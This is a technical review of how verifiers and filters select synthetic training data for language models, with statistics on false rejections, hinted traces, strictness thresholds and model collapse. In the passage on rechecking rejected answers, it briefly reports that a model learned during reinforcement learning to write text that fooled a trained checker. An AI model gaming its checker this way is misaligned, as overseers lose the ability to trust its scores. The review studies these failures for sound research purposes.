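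Traces written this way often give the answer before deriving it. With the answer shown, 47% of traces stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% otherwise. Training only on the 438 traces with an early answer gave 64.2% on MATH-500, while training on the other 497 gave 86.2%. Lee and colleagues then removed the line that first gave the answer from each of the 438 traces. This line was typically 1.4% of the text, but removing it raised the score to 88.8%. This was a single training run, though the effect is too large to be mostly noise.

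The trained student showed the same habit on new problems, where it had no answer to copy. It also failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on answer-hidden traces.

The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. The share of programs passing a set of coding tests similarly fell from 68.3% to 58.8%. The researchers found no reliable difference on two multiple-choice tests. This fits the medical results, where multiple-choice accuracy rose even as the explanations got worse.

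The experiment is directly relevant to STaR's rationalization step, because deleting the hint before training doesn't remove backward reasoning from the trace. To measure the harm, Lee and colleagues added hinted traces for failed problems to a set of ordinary correct traces. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% with the hinted traces and 95.2% without them. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 90.7% with them and 92.2% without them.

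Both models could already solve most of the test problems, so they had little to gain from extra examples. The model used for STaR in 2022 was far weaker, and rationalization may have been worthwhile there because it let the model train on problems it couldn't otherwise solve.

Singh and colleagues found the same copying in medicine. Their student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrote "ground truth is" followed by a disease in 33.9% of new cases, although its prompt contained no diagnosis. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those cases. Deleting the phrase from the training traces raised accuracy slightly, from 17.2% to 19.6%. The deletion takes one search-and-replace rule and leaves the number of examples unchanged.

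### Does checking the steps pay?

Some pipelines, such as the one for DRT, already use a judge model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether a cheaper, rule-based version improves training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote eight solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Zhang fine-tuned it on the solutions that passed a filter and repeated the process for five rounds. The strictest filter required a correct final answer and three further checks:

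- A program recomputes every equation it can find in the solution, and at least 80% must be right.
- If a named quantity changes by more than half between steps that are far apart, the solution fails.
- Simple constraints must hold. For example, a number of people can't be negative or fractional.

In the first round, 46,836 solutions had the right answer, and 30,983 of these passed the other checks. The step checks therefore rejected about 34% of the solutions that an answer filter would have kept. Zhang compared several filters after five rounds:

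| Filter | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| No filter | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Majority vote, no reference answer | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Correct answer and step checks | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Step checks gave the best results on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, even though they left a third less data than answer checks in the first round. The result without a filter is harder to interpret because Zhang kept only one random solution per problem, which gave the model less than a quarter as much data as with step checks. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so some of the five-point gap between step checks and answer checks could be chance. The GSM8K result is better evidence because its test set has 1,319 problems.

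The low starting scores are also a concern. Zhang allowed at most 2,048 tokens per answer. Lee and colleagues measured 96.0% on MATH-500 for a closely related model, Qwen3-4B, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Many of the answers in Zhang's tests probably hit the limit before they were complete, so some of the gains may come from learning to finish sooner. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit would help.

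*Curing Miracle Steps* found larger benefits in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones. The researchers compared a reward for correct answers with one that scored the whole solution against criteria written for each problem. With the answer reward, the model solved 26.7% of problems from the 2024 AIME exam with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts. With the criteria-based reward, it solved 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common.

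For images, Uppaal and colleagues corrected false steps instead of discarding the trace. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for the first false visual claim, then had the model that wrote it try up to three times to rewrite it before continuing. This raised one model's accuracy by 4 to 9 points on three benchmarks but lowered OpenVLThinker's by 3 points on MMVP. They didn't train on the corrected traces, so the effect on a student model is unknown. About 40% of the steps sent back for rewriting still failed after three attempts, so a pipeline using this method would still need to discard many traces.

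### How often are the step checkers wrong?

Zhang's arithmetic check lets through a solution with one wrong equation in five. It also passes any solution in which it finds no equations, and in the first round it found none in about 22% of the solutions with correct answers. The consistency check may fail a sound solution that uses "total" for a cost and later for a number of people, because it can treat this as a contradiction.

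False rejects may explain part of the 34% of correct-answer solutions that failed at least one check. That rate is very high for grade-school problems, given that Lewkowycz and colleagues found flaws in only 8% of a much older model's correct answers to harder problems. The three checks passed 84.1%, 87.2% and 91.8% of correct-answer solutions. If failures on different checks were unrelated, 67.3% would pass all three, and 66.3% did. Badly reasoned solutions should tend to fail several checks at once, which would have raised the share passing all three above 67.3%.

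Zhang estimates false rejection at 1.8% to 3.5%, based on a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions. But 3.5% of 100 isn't a whole number, so it's unclear what the estimate measures.

Model judges can assess claims that a program can't parse, but their estimates of how many are false differ. In the medical study, the share of wrong steps before training was 9.7% according to GLM-4-32B, 18.2% according to Hunyuan-A13B and 30.6% according to Kimi-K2.6. The two smaller judges also gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. All three found more errors after training, so they are more useful for comparing models than for deciding which traces to keep. Even the two clinical experts gave the same label to only 81.6% of steps.

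Uppaal and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with human annotators on 300 image traces. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of visual steps in a trace but only 0.69 for the number of false ones. These correlations compare only counts, so Claude and the annotators could have agreed on the number while marking different steps.

A checker's mistakes also add up over a long trace. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, a flawless ten-step trace has a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰). The medical teacher's explanations averaged 5.7 steps, and Kimi flagged 17.3% of the steps. If flags were independent, a filter that required every step to pass would keep about 34% of the explanations. At the error rates the two experts found, it would keep 61% or 78%.

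## Which correct annotations does a filter throw away, and can they be recovered?

Step checks discard many sound traces, and checks that compare only final answers also reject some correct ones. Papers often report recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, so a recall of 86% means a false reject rate of 14%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, or one minus the residual error rate.

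### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label models' answers as right or wrong. On the answers of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three widely used checkers each had a precision above 99%, but their average recall (the share of correct answers they accepted) was 86%, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 86% to 93% for the study's average recall. On general science questions, one of the checkers accepted 47% of the correct answers.

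Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve and whose correct answers the rules wrongly reject. A developer who switches to a stronger teacher model may therefore lose a larger share of the teacher's correct answers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times. They collected the 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format but failed a rule-based check. Two language models compared these with the reference answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with one.

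The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The false reject rate must be much lower than 38.5%. If the checker accepted nearly all of the other 774,000 or so responses, it discarded roughly 10% of all correct responses.

The most common cause of rejecting a correct answer was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, as when the reference says "any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". Formatting came next, such as a missing degree sign, followed by notation, such as writing k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Some cases are debatable, since the researchers count 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7 and 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, but a strict teacher might mark both answers wrong.

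Small details of a checker's software also have a large effect on how many correct answers it rejects. In an audit by Xin that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the reference. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on the kinds of answer it was supposed to handle. These losses are easy to fix once someone looks at the rejected answers.

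Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing questions with simple numerical answers, but that narrows the data. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions and another on 5,000 questions with harder-to-check answers, using the same rule-based checker for both. On a test of questions with hard-to-check answers, the first copy scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. The two training sets differed in other ways, so the gap isn't due only to answer format.

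### Wrong references and defective tests

When a reference answer is wrong, the filter rejects the correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the reference.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent answer. The same problem affects code, where the survey reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks.

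Generated tests can be worse. In another audit in the survey, Rajan had a language model write new tests to close loopholes in existing ones. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. A developer can catch this fault by running every new test on a known working solution, if one exists.

### Judges reject correct answers to hard questions

A model judge without a reference answer has a different weakness, in that it rejects correct answers far more often when the question is hard. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to maths, knowledge and logic questions, and measured a question's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the questions and 0.6% to the easiest. These are the two false reject rates that Gupta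 and Joshi report.

The judges often worked out their own solution and compared the response with it. Their solutions were wrong more often on hard questions, which made correct responses look wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. More capable judges were barely more accurate on the hardest questions. The judges ranged from 2-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, and current models would solve many of these questions easily. But developers now generate data from harder questions, and judges probably still make this mistake on those.

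The overall false reject rate can hide this. Suppose a teacher answers 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, and the judge has the two false reject rates above:

| | Easy | Hard | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Correct answers | 760 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Correct answers discarded | 5 | 39 | 89% |
| Correct answers kept | 755 | 41 | 5.2% |

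The judge discards 44 of 840 correct answers, an overall false reject rate of about 5%, but it discards almost half of the correct answers to hard questions. These were already scarce because the teacher failed most of the hard questions. The hard examples it keeps are also less reliable than the easy ones. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, 12 of the 53 hard examples it keeps are wrong, compared with 4 of the 759 easy ones. A developer who audits only a random sample of the whole dataset would see few hard examples and could easily miss both problems.

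### Rejecting outputs before they are finished

Some pipelines save compute by rejecting an output while the teacher is still writing it. In *Know When To Fold 'Em*, Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026) check the question before the solution starts, the partial solution at the halfway point and the complete solution at the end. Their rules check for arithmetic errors, unexpected negative numbers, suspicious phrases and numbers that are far too large for the problem.

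To measure how many good solutions the early checks discard, the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B finish 1,000 solutions for each of seven benchmarks, then ran those checks on the partial text. The checks would have stopped between 2.4% and 4.2% of the good solutions (3.2% on average), which the paper calls "false positives". A solution counted as good if it passed the pipeline's own final checks, so the test measures whether the early and late checks agree. It doesn't count correct solutions that both reject.

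The share of good solutions a filter discards depends on its settings. On grade-school maths problems, moving the mid-solution cutoff from 30% to 80% raised that share from 1.2% to 11.3%, while the share of tokens saved rose from 22% to 58%. If the cutoff is the point where the check runs, both shares should have fallen, because a later check is based on more of the solution and leaves fewer tokens to save.

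It is also unclear why the pipeline stops the teacher in the worked example. The problem says that downloads in the second month were four times the first month's 60, but the teacher writes 3 × 60 = 180. The pipeline stops generation after 254 tokens instead of 875, although the arithmetic is correct and none of the published rules would obviously flag the equation.

Chowdhury and colleagues present a proof that early rejection doesn't bias data quality. It shows that expected final quality, averaged over all outputs at the point where they stop, equals the average under full generation. Because this average includes the rejected outputs, the result doesn't establish that the kept outputs are a fair sample. For example, a rule against unexpected negative numbers could remove correct solutions to some kinds of problem more often than to others.

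Early rejection also makes recovery harder, because an unfinished solution has no final answer for a second checker to evaluate. To estimate how many rejected solutions would have been correct, a developer has to let the model finish a random sample of them.

### Rechecking the rejected pile

When the output is complete, a second model can recheck rejected answers. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, receives the question, the reference and the teacher's answer only after a rule-based checker has rejected that answer. It can therefore add answers to the dataset, some of them wrong, but can't remove any that the rules accepted.

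Xu and colleagues tested TinyV in reinforcement learning. It raised the average score on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, and added about 6% overhead to training. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from a 10-point rise on the test of hard-to-check answers. Its scores on the other three tests changed by +1.0, −1.2 and +0.8 points. The researchers chose training questions on which the rules were known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

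The TinyV paper says rejection sampling should benefit similarly but doesn't test this. Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper also doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues measured how well other models recover correct answers that the rules had rejected. A general 7-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered 59% of them, and 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for checking recovered 86%, with 10% wrong. These error rates are much higher than those of the rules because so many of the rejected answers are wrong. But the recovered answers are a small part of the final dataset, so precision stayed above 98% when a model was added to the rules, and total recall rose by about 3 points.

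The best combination raised the average on six maths tests from 55.0% to 57.3% but took 25.7% more training time. With one specially trained checker, the model learned during training to write text that fooled the checker. This is less of a danger in ordinary filtering, because a teacher model that writes a fixed dataset gets no reward for fooling the checker.

Rechecking an answer with a second model doesn't help when the reference is wrong, because the second model compares the answer with the same reference. The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong references was to verify them again.

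### Generating more candidates

Developers can also accept the losses and generate more data. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* gives the clearest early test of this. The researchers applied the round-trip check to questions written for given answers, then used the results to train two question-answering models, BERT-Large and a stronger model with 345 million parameters. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the human answer, averaged over five runs.

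| Source of answers | Filter | Questions kept | 345M model | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Model | Round trip | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Model | Round trip, two questions per answer | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |
| People | None | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| People | Round trip | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| People | Round trip, two questions per answer | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |

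With model-generated answers, filtering removed 59% of the questions and still raised the 345M model's score by 7.2 points. When people had chosen the answers, filtering removed 43% of the questions, but the stronger model gained only 0.6 points and BERT-Large lost 2.5. The researchers concluded that the filter was discarding questions with good answers and that BERT-Large needed more examples. They didn't review the discarded questions, and some must have been badly written, but the drop suggests that losing examples hurt BERT-Large more than removing errors helped it.

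Writing two questions for each answer and checking both more than made up for the loss. The filter kept almost the same share of candidates as with one question, about 40% for model-generated answers and 56% for human ones. New questions replaced the discarded ones, which were not recovered. This method requires twice as much generation and checking.

Replacing a 345-million-parameter filter model with one of 1.2 billion parameters also raised the number of questions kept from 144,322 to 184,992 and the 345M model's score from 85.9 to 87.1. The researchers suggest that the larger filter could answer more of the valid questions.

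Sampling more candidates helps most when correct ones are rejected at random. If the checker can't parse the reference, or the judge can't interpret the problem, every correct attempt may be rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

When the reference answer is wrong, the filter rejects every correct attempt, and extra attempts make it more likely that the error enters the dataset. If a teacher gives the same wrong answer as the reference in 5% of its attempts, one attempt has a 5% chance of adding the error, but with 16 attempts the chance that at least one matches is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

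### Rewriting and partial hints

Rewriting keeps the rejected example and changes the part that failed the check. HalluciDoctor did this for image descriptions, and models trained on the rewritten descriptions hallucinated less. Rewriting is riskiest when the filter rejected an example by mistake, because the rewriter then changes correct text. Even when the error is real, the rewriter may change the wrong words, as the HalDec-Bench results suggest.

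When the teacher can't solve a problem, there is no correct annotation to recover, but the problem can still be kept. Showing the teacher the full answer takes little effort but can make the student much worse, as happened in the experiments with answer-conditioned traces. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) instead reveal as little as possible. Their teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, works on a competition problem without access to the solution. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a human-written solution and acts as a tutor.

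When the teacher's finished solution fails the tutor's check, the tutor finds the last useful paragraph of the reasoning, and the pipeline deletes everything after it. The tutor then inserts a hint, and the teacher continues from there. The weakest hint only names the next goal, and the strongest carries out the one step where the teacher is stuck. Hints get stronger when the teacher makes no progress and weaker when it does.

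The teacher tended to ignore these hints, often starting the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and going back to its old approach. The researchers therefore had the tutor rewrite each hint in the teacher's style and blocked such words for the next 200 tokens.

Of 2,500 problems, the teacher solved 768 unaided. Hints added another 1,362, which raised the yield from 31% to 85%. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter student on several versions of the data and tested it on problems from AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, and on olympiad proofs scored from 0 to 7:

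| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 |
| Unaided successes and hinted traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 |
| Same, without traces damaged in editing | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 |
| Same, also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 |

The cleaned hinted data beat the full set of unaided attempts by 3.9 points on AIME (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9), with fewer examples. Its 4.6-point lead over the unaided successes is harder to interpret, because that set was less than half the size. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of giving the teacher more unaided attempts. Some of the teacher's "failures" may have been correct, because the tutor judged each solution several times and a solution passed only if every verdict was positive.

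The hinted traces needed their own filter. Without one, the gain on AIME was only 1.0 point (95% interval −2.4 to 4.3). In 238 traces, the tutor had given the strongest hints without any verified progress, and removing most of these made the student more likely to finish its proofs. After training on the 2,009 traces, the student also wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, even with no tutor present. Mahdavi and colleagues haven't tested how weak the tutor could be, so the method currently requires a model stronger than the teacher and a written solution to every problem.

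## How strict should a filter be when strictness costs data?

A stricter filter usually removes correct examples along with the errors. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, a developer needs to measure accuracy and volume in the same unit. In a simple case, the developer can use a measure from statistics, the number of perfectly labelled examples that would be as useful as the noisy set.

### Counting effective examples

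Suppose every annotation is a yes or a no, and each is wrong with probability r, regardless of the question and of the other annotations. Angluin and Laird introduced this model of random label errors. Under it, N examples are worth about

N(1 − 2r)²

clean ones. If 22 labels in 100 are wrong, they cancel 22 of the 78 correct ones, which leaves a net signal of 56. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) derives the same factor, 1 − 2r, for a classifier that averages its training examples. Averaging reduces random noise only with the square root of the number of examples, so a signal 0.56 times as strong requires 1/0.56², or about 3.2 times, as many of them.

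In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) proved an upper bound on the error of a simple linear classifier in which N and r appear only as N(1 − 2r)². *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) gives a similar result for majority votes, where the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2r)². Both results cover very simple learners, so the formula is only a rough guide for a language model.

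The table applies it to 10,000 candidates with the error rates from the VisionFoundry audit. The second filter, which is hypothetical, removes every remaining error but also half of the data.

| Filter | Examples kept | Share wrong | Effective examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 22% | 3,140 |
| One | 7,140 | 1% | 6,860 |
| Two | 3,570 | 0% | 3,570 |

The first filter more than doubles the effective number of examples, and the second undoes almost all of that gain. Removing the last 1% of errors helps only as much as adding about 4% more data, so the second filter would have to keep at least 96% of the examples to be worth using.

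Developers often move a threshold, which adds or removes a batch of borderline examples. By the same formula, adding a small batch helps if its error rate is below (1 + 2r)/4, where r is the error rate of the examples already kept. For a nearly clean set, that is about 25%. Adding 1,000 borderline examples to the 7,140 above would raise the effective number from 6,860 to about 7,090 if 20% of them were wrong, but lower it to about 6,720 if 30% were wrong. A developer choosing a threshold should therefore audit the examples close to it, because the average error rate of the whole set doesn't show whether including them would help.

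Labels with more than two options need a different formula. *Who Said What* (2017) uses mutual information, which measures how much a noisy label reveals about the true one. The paper predicted that 60,000 labels of handwritten digits, only 20% of them correct, would be as useful as about 1,148 clean labels. In the experiment, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. For the three rows of the table, mutual information gives roughly 2,400, 6,570 and 3,570, so the ranking is the same.

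The toy model leaves out at least three things that matter for real annotations:

- **Systematic errors.** Random errors average out, but repeated ones don't. If a teacher calls every grey suitcase red in yellow light, more data only teaches the mistake more thoroughly.
- **Difficulty.** A correct answer to an easy question counts as much as a correct answer to a hard one, although filters discard more of the hard ones and the student may learn more from them.
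- **Diversity.** A hundred nearly identical solutions to one problem count as a hundred examples.

A simulation by Das and colleagues illustrates how harmless random errors can be. They trained a two-class classifier on randomly corrupted labels, replaced all the labels with the classifier's predictions, and trained it again. Its test accuracy rose from 89% to 97.67% without an outside verifier. Retraining didn't help when the two classes were closer together.

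### When is an imperfect verifier good enough?

If data were unlimited, N(1 − 2r)² could grow without limit for any r below 50%, so a filter would only have to leave more correct labels than wrong ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues proved a version of this in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024). Model collapse is the loss of performance that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models.

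In their theoretical setting, a model labels points from two overlapping clusters, an imperfect verifier filters the labels, and a linear classifier trains on the rest. With the false accept rate a and the false reject rate b, the breakdown point is

e* = (1 − b) / (1 − b + a)

As the amount of data goes to infinity, the student matches the best possible classifier if the raw error rate is below e*. If the rate is above e*, the student learns the two labels the wrong way round and gets everything wrong. At e*, exactly half of the accepted labels are wrong. The transition is sharp because, with infinite data, even a tiny majority of correct or wrong labels determines what the student learns.

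Without a filter, e* is 50%, and with a perfect verifier it is 100%. The audited rates from earlier would put it at about 97% for VisionFoundry's verifier and 66% for the Teacher-Answer gate, which accepted nearly half of all wrong answers. Both are easily good enough for a typical teacher by this standard, but the standard is very lenient because it assumes unlimited data and doesn't account for the resources needed to get it.

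Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment with real neural networks. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the truth, and the model got about 20% of matrices right. They then used this model to generate answers for millions of new matrices, and trained new transformers from scratch on this generated data.

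A model trained on 10 million unverified examples, 50 times as many as its generator was trained on, was less accurate than the generator. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier selected the same number of examples. This comparison doesn't count the extra attempts needed to fill the verified set. A generator that is right 20% of the time needs about 50 million attempts to produce 10 million correct answers.

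The researchers also simulated verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the student overtook the generator at an e* of about 0.65, which means keeping 54% of the wrong answers. By the 1% standard, about two thirds of the training answers would still have been wrong. Many of them were probably near misses, since the generator was within 2% of the truth for 67% of matrices. A developer whose verifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts can't distinguish near misses, which may still be useful for training, from answers that are far off.

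When the verifier is weak, training on more of the data it accepts can make the student worse. In a simulation with linear models, Feng and colleagues used a verifier that would misclassify about 8% of points. Students trained on around 10,000 accepted examples did better than students trained on more. This is probably because the first few thousand examples mostly reduce random noise, and after that, students mostly learn the verifier's mistakes.

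A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a news summary dataset and had it summarize all the articles. They then kept the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the summaries according to different verifiers. Selecting by word overlap with human summaries worked best. A model trained on the top 12.5% was better than one trained on the entire human-written dataset. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability also produced a model better than the generator. But selecting with Llama-3, which writes better summaries, was about as good as choosing at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that selecting with Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn, and that Llama-3's scores had less to do with the quality of Llama-2's text.

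### Can a perfect verifier be too strict?

When data is limited, a stricter threshold can make the student worse even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, worked out when this happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Pre-train.** Fit a model with d coefficients to n real examples. Its predictions are typically off by about √(d/n). In their simulations d is 20 and n is 2,000, so the typical error is 0.1.
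2. **Generate.** Have the model answer m new questions, and add random noise of typical size σ to each answer. The noise plays the role of temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is.
3. **Verify.** Accept an answer only if it is within a distance δ of the truth. A smaller δ is a stricter threshold.
4. **Fine-tune.** Fit the model again to the accepted answers. Full fine-tuning updates all d coefficients, while partial fine-tuning updates s of them and freezes the rest.

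The filter accepts an answer with probability roughly δ/√(σ² + d/n), capped at 1. The square root is the typical total error of a generated answer, which combines the model's own error with the added noise. When the threshold δ is strict, halving it therefore halves the amount of accepted data.

The formula splits the student's remaining error into bias and variance. The bias comes from the pre-trained model's own mistakes, which skew the answers it generates. A strict threshold reduces this bias by selecting answers in which the noise cancelled the model's mistake. Under full fine-tuning, the bias is about d/n multiplied by (δ/σ)⁴ when the threshold δ is below the noise level σ, so halving δ cuts it to a sixteenth. When δ is larger than σ, the bias is about d/n. If there is very little noise, it rarely cancels the mistakes, and the bias does not fall.

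The variance comes from the limited number of accepted answers. It grows with the number of coefficients to update and with the squared spread of the accepted answers, and shrinks as more answers are accepted. When the noise is larger than the model's own error and the threshold is strict, halving δ cuts the squared spread to a quarter but only halves the number of accepted answers, so the variance falls by half. Under full fine-tuning, both terms fall, and a stricter threshold keeps helping as long as enough answers remain for the formula to apply.

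Partial fine-tuning is different because the frozen coefficients keep their errors. The updated coefficients have to fit whatever the frozen ones leave unexplained, which adds a squared error of about (d − s)/n that no threshold can remove. Ignoring constants, the variance becomes

(sσ/m) × (δ + (d − s)/(nδ))

As δ gets smaller, the first term in the second bracket falls and the second rises, so the variance is lowest at an intermediate value, near δ = √((d − s)/n). With 10 of the 20 coefficients frozen, this value is about 0.07, and the bracket equals 0.14. At δ = 0.01 the bracket equals 0.51, because too few answers are left to average out the frozen errors. This case could be relevant to language models, since developers often update only a small share of a model's parameters to save memory.

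Too strict a threshold can also hurt full fine-tuning. When generation noise is low, the verifier mostly accepts questions the model already answers well. Tightening the threshold then discards data without reducing the bias. Rejection sampling has a similar problem if the teacher gives nearly the same answer on every attempt.

Sheen and Zhou tested this on real data by predicting how similar people would judge two sentences to be, on a scale from 0 to 5. They pre-trained a linear model on 2,048 pairs, generated 32,000 noisy scores for other pairs, and accepted a score if it was close enough to the human score. They tried 11 thresholds, from 0.038 to 3.8. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest test error under both partial and full fine-tuning.

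The result for full fine-tuning doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes a perfect reference and enough accepted data. Human similarity scores are noisy, as the researchers note, so a filter that requires a very close match partly selects for agreement with that noise. The strictest thresholds may also have left too few scores to fit the model's 762 coefficients.

### What happens over repeated rounds?

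Many developers repeat the cycle, as in STaR, with each new model generating the data for the next. A verifier's bias can then accumulate with each round.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, also studied linear regression, but their verifier accepts answers close to its own estimate of the truth, which may be wrong. In one round, removing answers far from that estimate lowers the variance but also biases the student towards that estimate. The student improves if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. The same verifier can therefore help a student trained on little real data and harm one that was already accurate.

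Over many rounds, with enough new data in each, the student converges to the verifier's estimate, and strictness only affects how quickly. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the student reached the wrong estimate sooner under a stricter rule. If the bias is small, the student may improve for several rounds before it stalls or gets worse, and a developer who watches only the verifier's acceptance rate could miss when this happens.

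An experiment with handwritten digits had a similar pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. They measured quality with FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The best retrained generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality got much worse when they retrained the generator without a verifier.

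However, the verifier in the successful run had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator got information from them indirectly. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or a decline.

Sheen and Zhou extended their analysis to repeated full fine-tuning with a perfect verifier. They showed that a threshold well below the noise level shrinks the original model's error by at least a constant factor each round. The remaining error depends on how much data each round provides. With a loose threshold, the number of rounds needed to remove a given share of the error grows at least as fast as (δ/σ)².

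Even a perfect filter can't supply a correct answer that the model never generates. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an outside source of answers, such as human annotators. In each round, the model attempts every problem several times, the filter keeps the correct attempts, and the outside source answers the problems that the model failed. The next model trains on the correct attempts and the unfiltered outside answers.

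The researchers proved that the model eventually answers nearly all of the training problems correctly if at least a fixed share β of the outside answers is correct in every round. β can be very small, but the number of rounds needed grows with 1/β. The proof assumes an exact quality check for the model's own answers and a model that can reproduce its training data perfectly, and it does not cover new problems.

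They tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The outside source was the original Gemma model, which was allowed 56,000 extra attempts per round.

| Training data over five rounds | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% |
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% |
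| Same, with half of the outside answers wrong | 43.8% |

The unfiltered data made the model worse, and filtering by answer raised its accuracy by 15 points. But adding outside answers, half of them wrong, raised it by nearly 7 more. Part of that gain probably came from the extra attempts, which the filter-only run didn't have. When the outside answers were to random problems instead of failed ones, accuracy was still 42.0% to 42.6%. On a small set of coding problems, filtering alone did about as well as the full method.

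The half-wrong batch has an error rate far above the toy model's 25% limit for borderline data. It still helped, perhaps because the correct half included solutions to problems that the model being trained couldn't otherwise learn from, and because the wrong answers varied too much for it to learn any particular mistake.

### How many tests should code have to pass?

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, varied the strictness of a real filter. In most of their experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programming problems, solutions and tests, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that passed. Each run used 70,000 of these examples and 70,000 publicly available code examples. Because the amount of data was fixed, the results measure how strictness changes the content of the data, but not the effect of having less data.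 The scores are the average share of programming tasks that the fine-tuned model solved on its first attempt.

The researchers first required solutions to pass one, two, three or four generated tests. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. Hard problems made up a smaller share of the data as the number of tests rose. If each test independently fails 10% of correct solutions, four tests will discard 34% of them (1 − 0.9⁴). The loss is probably larger for hard problems, because a model is more likely to write faulty tests for them.

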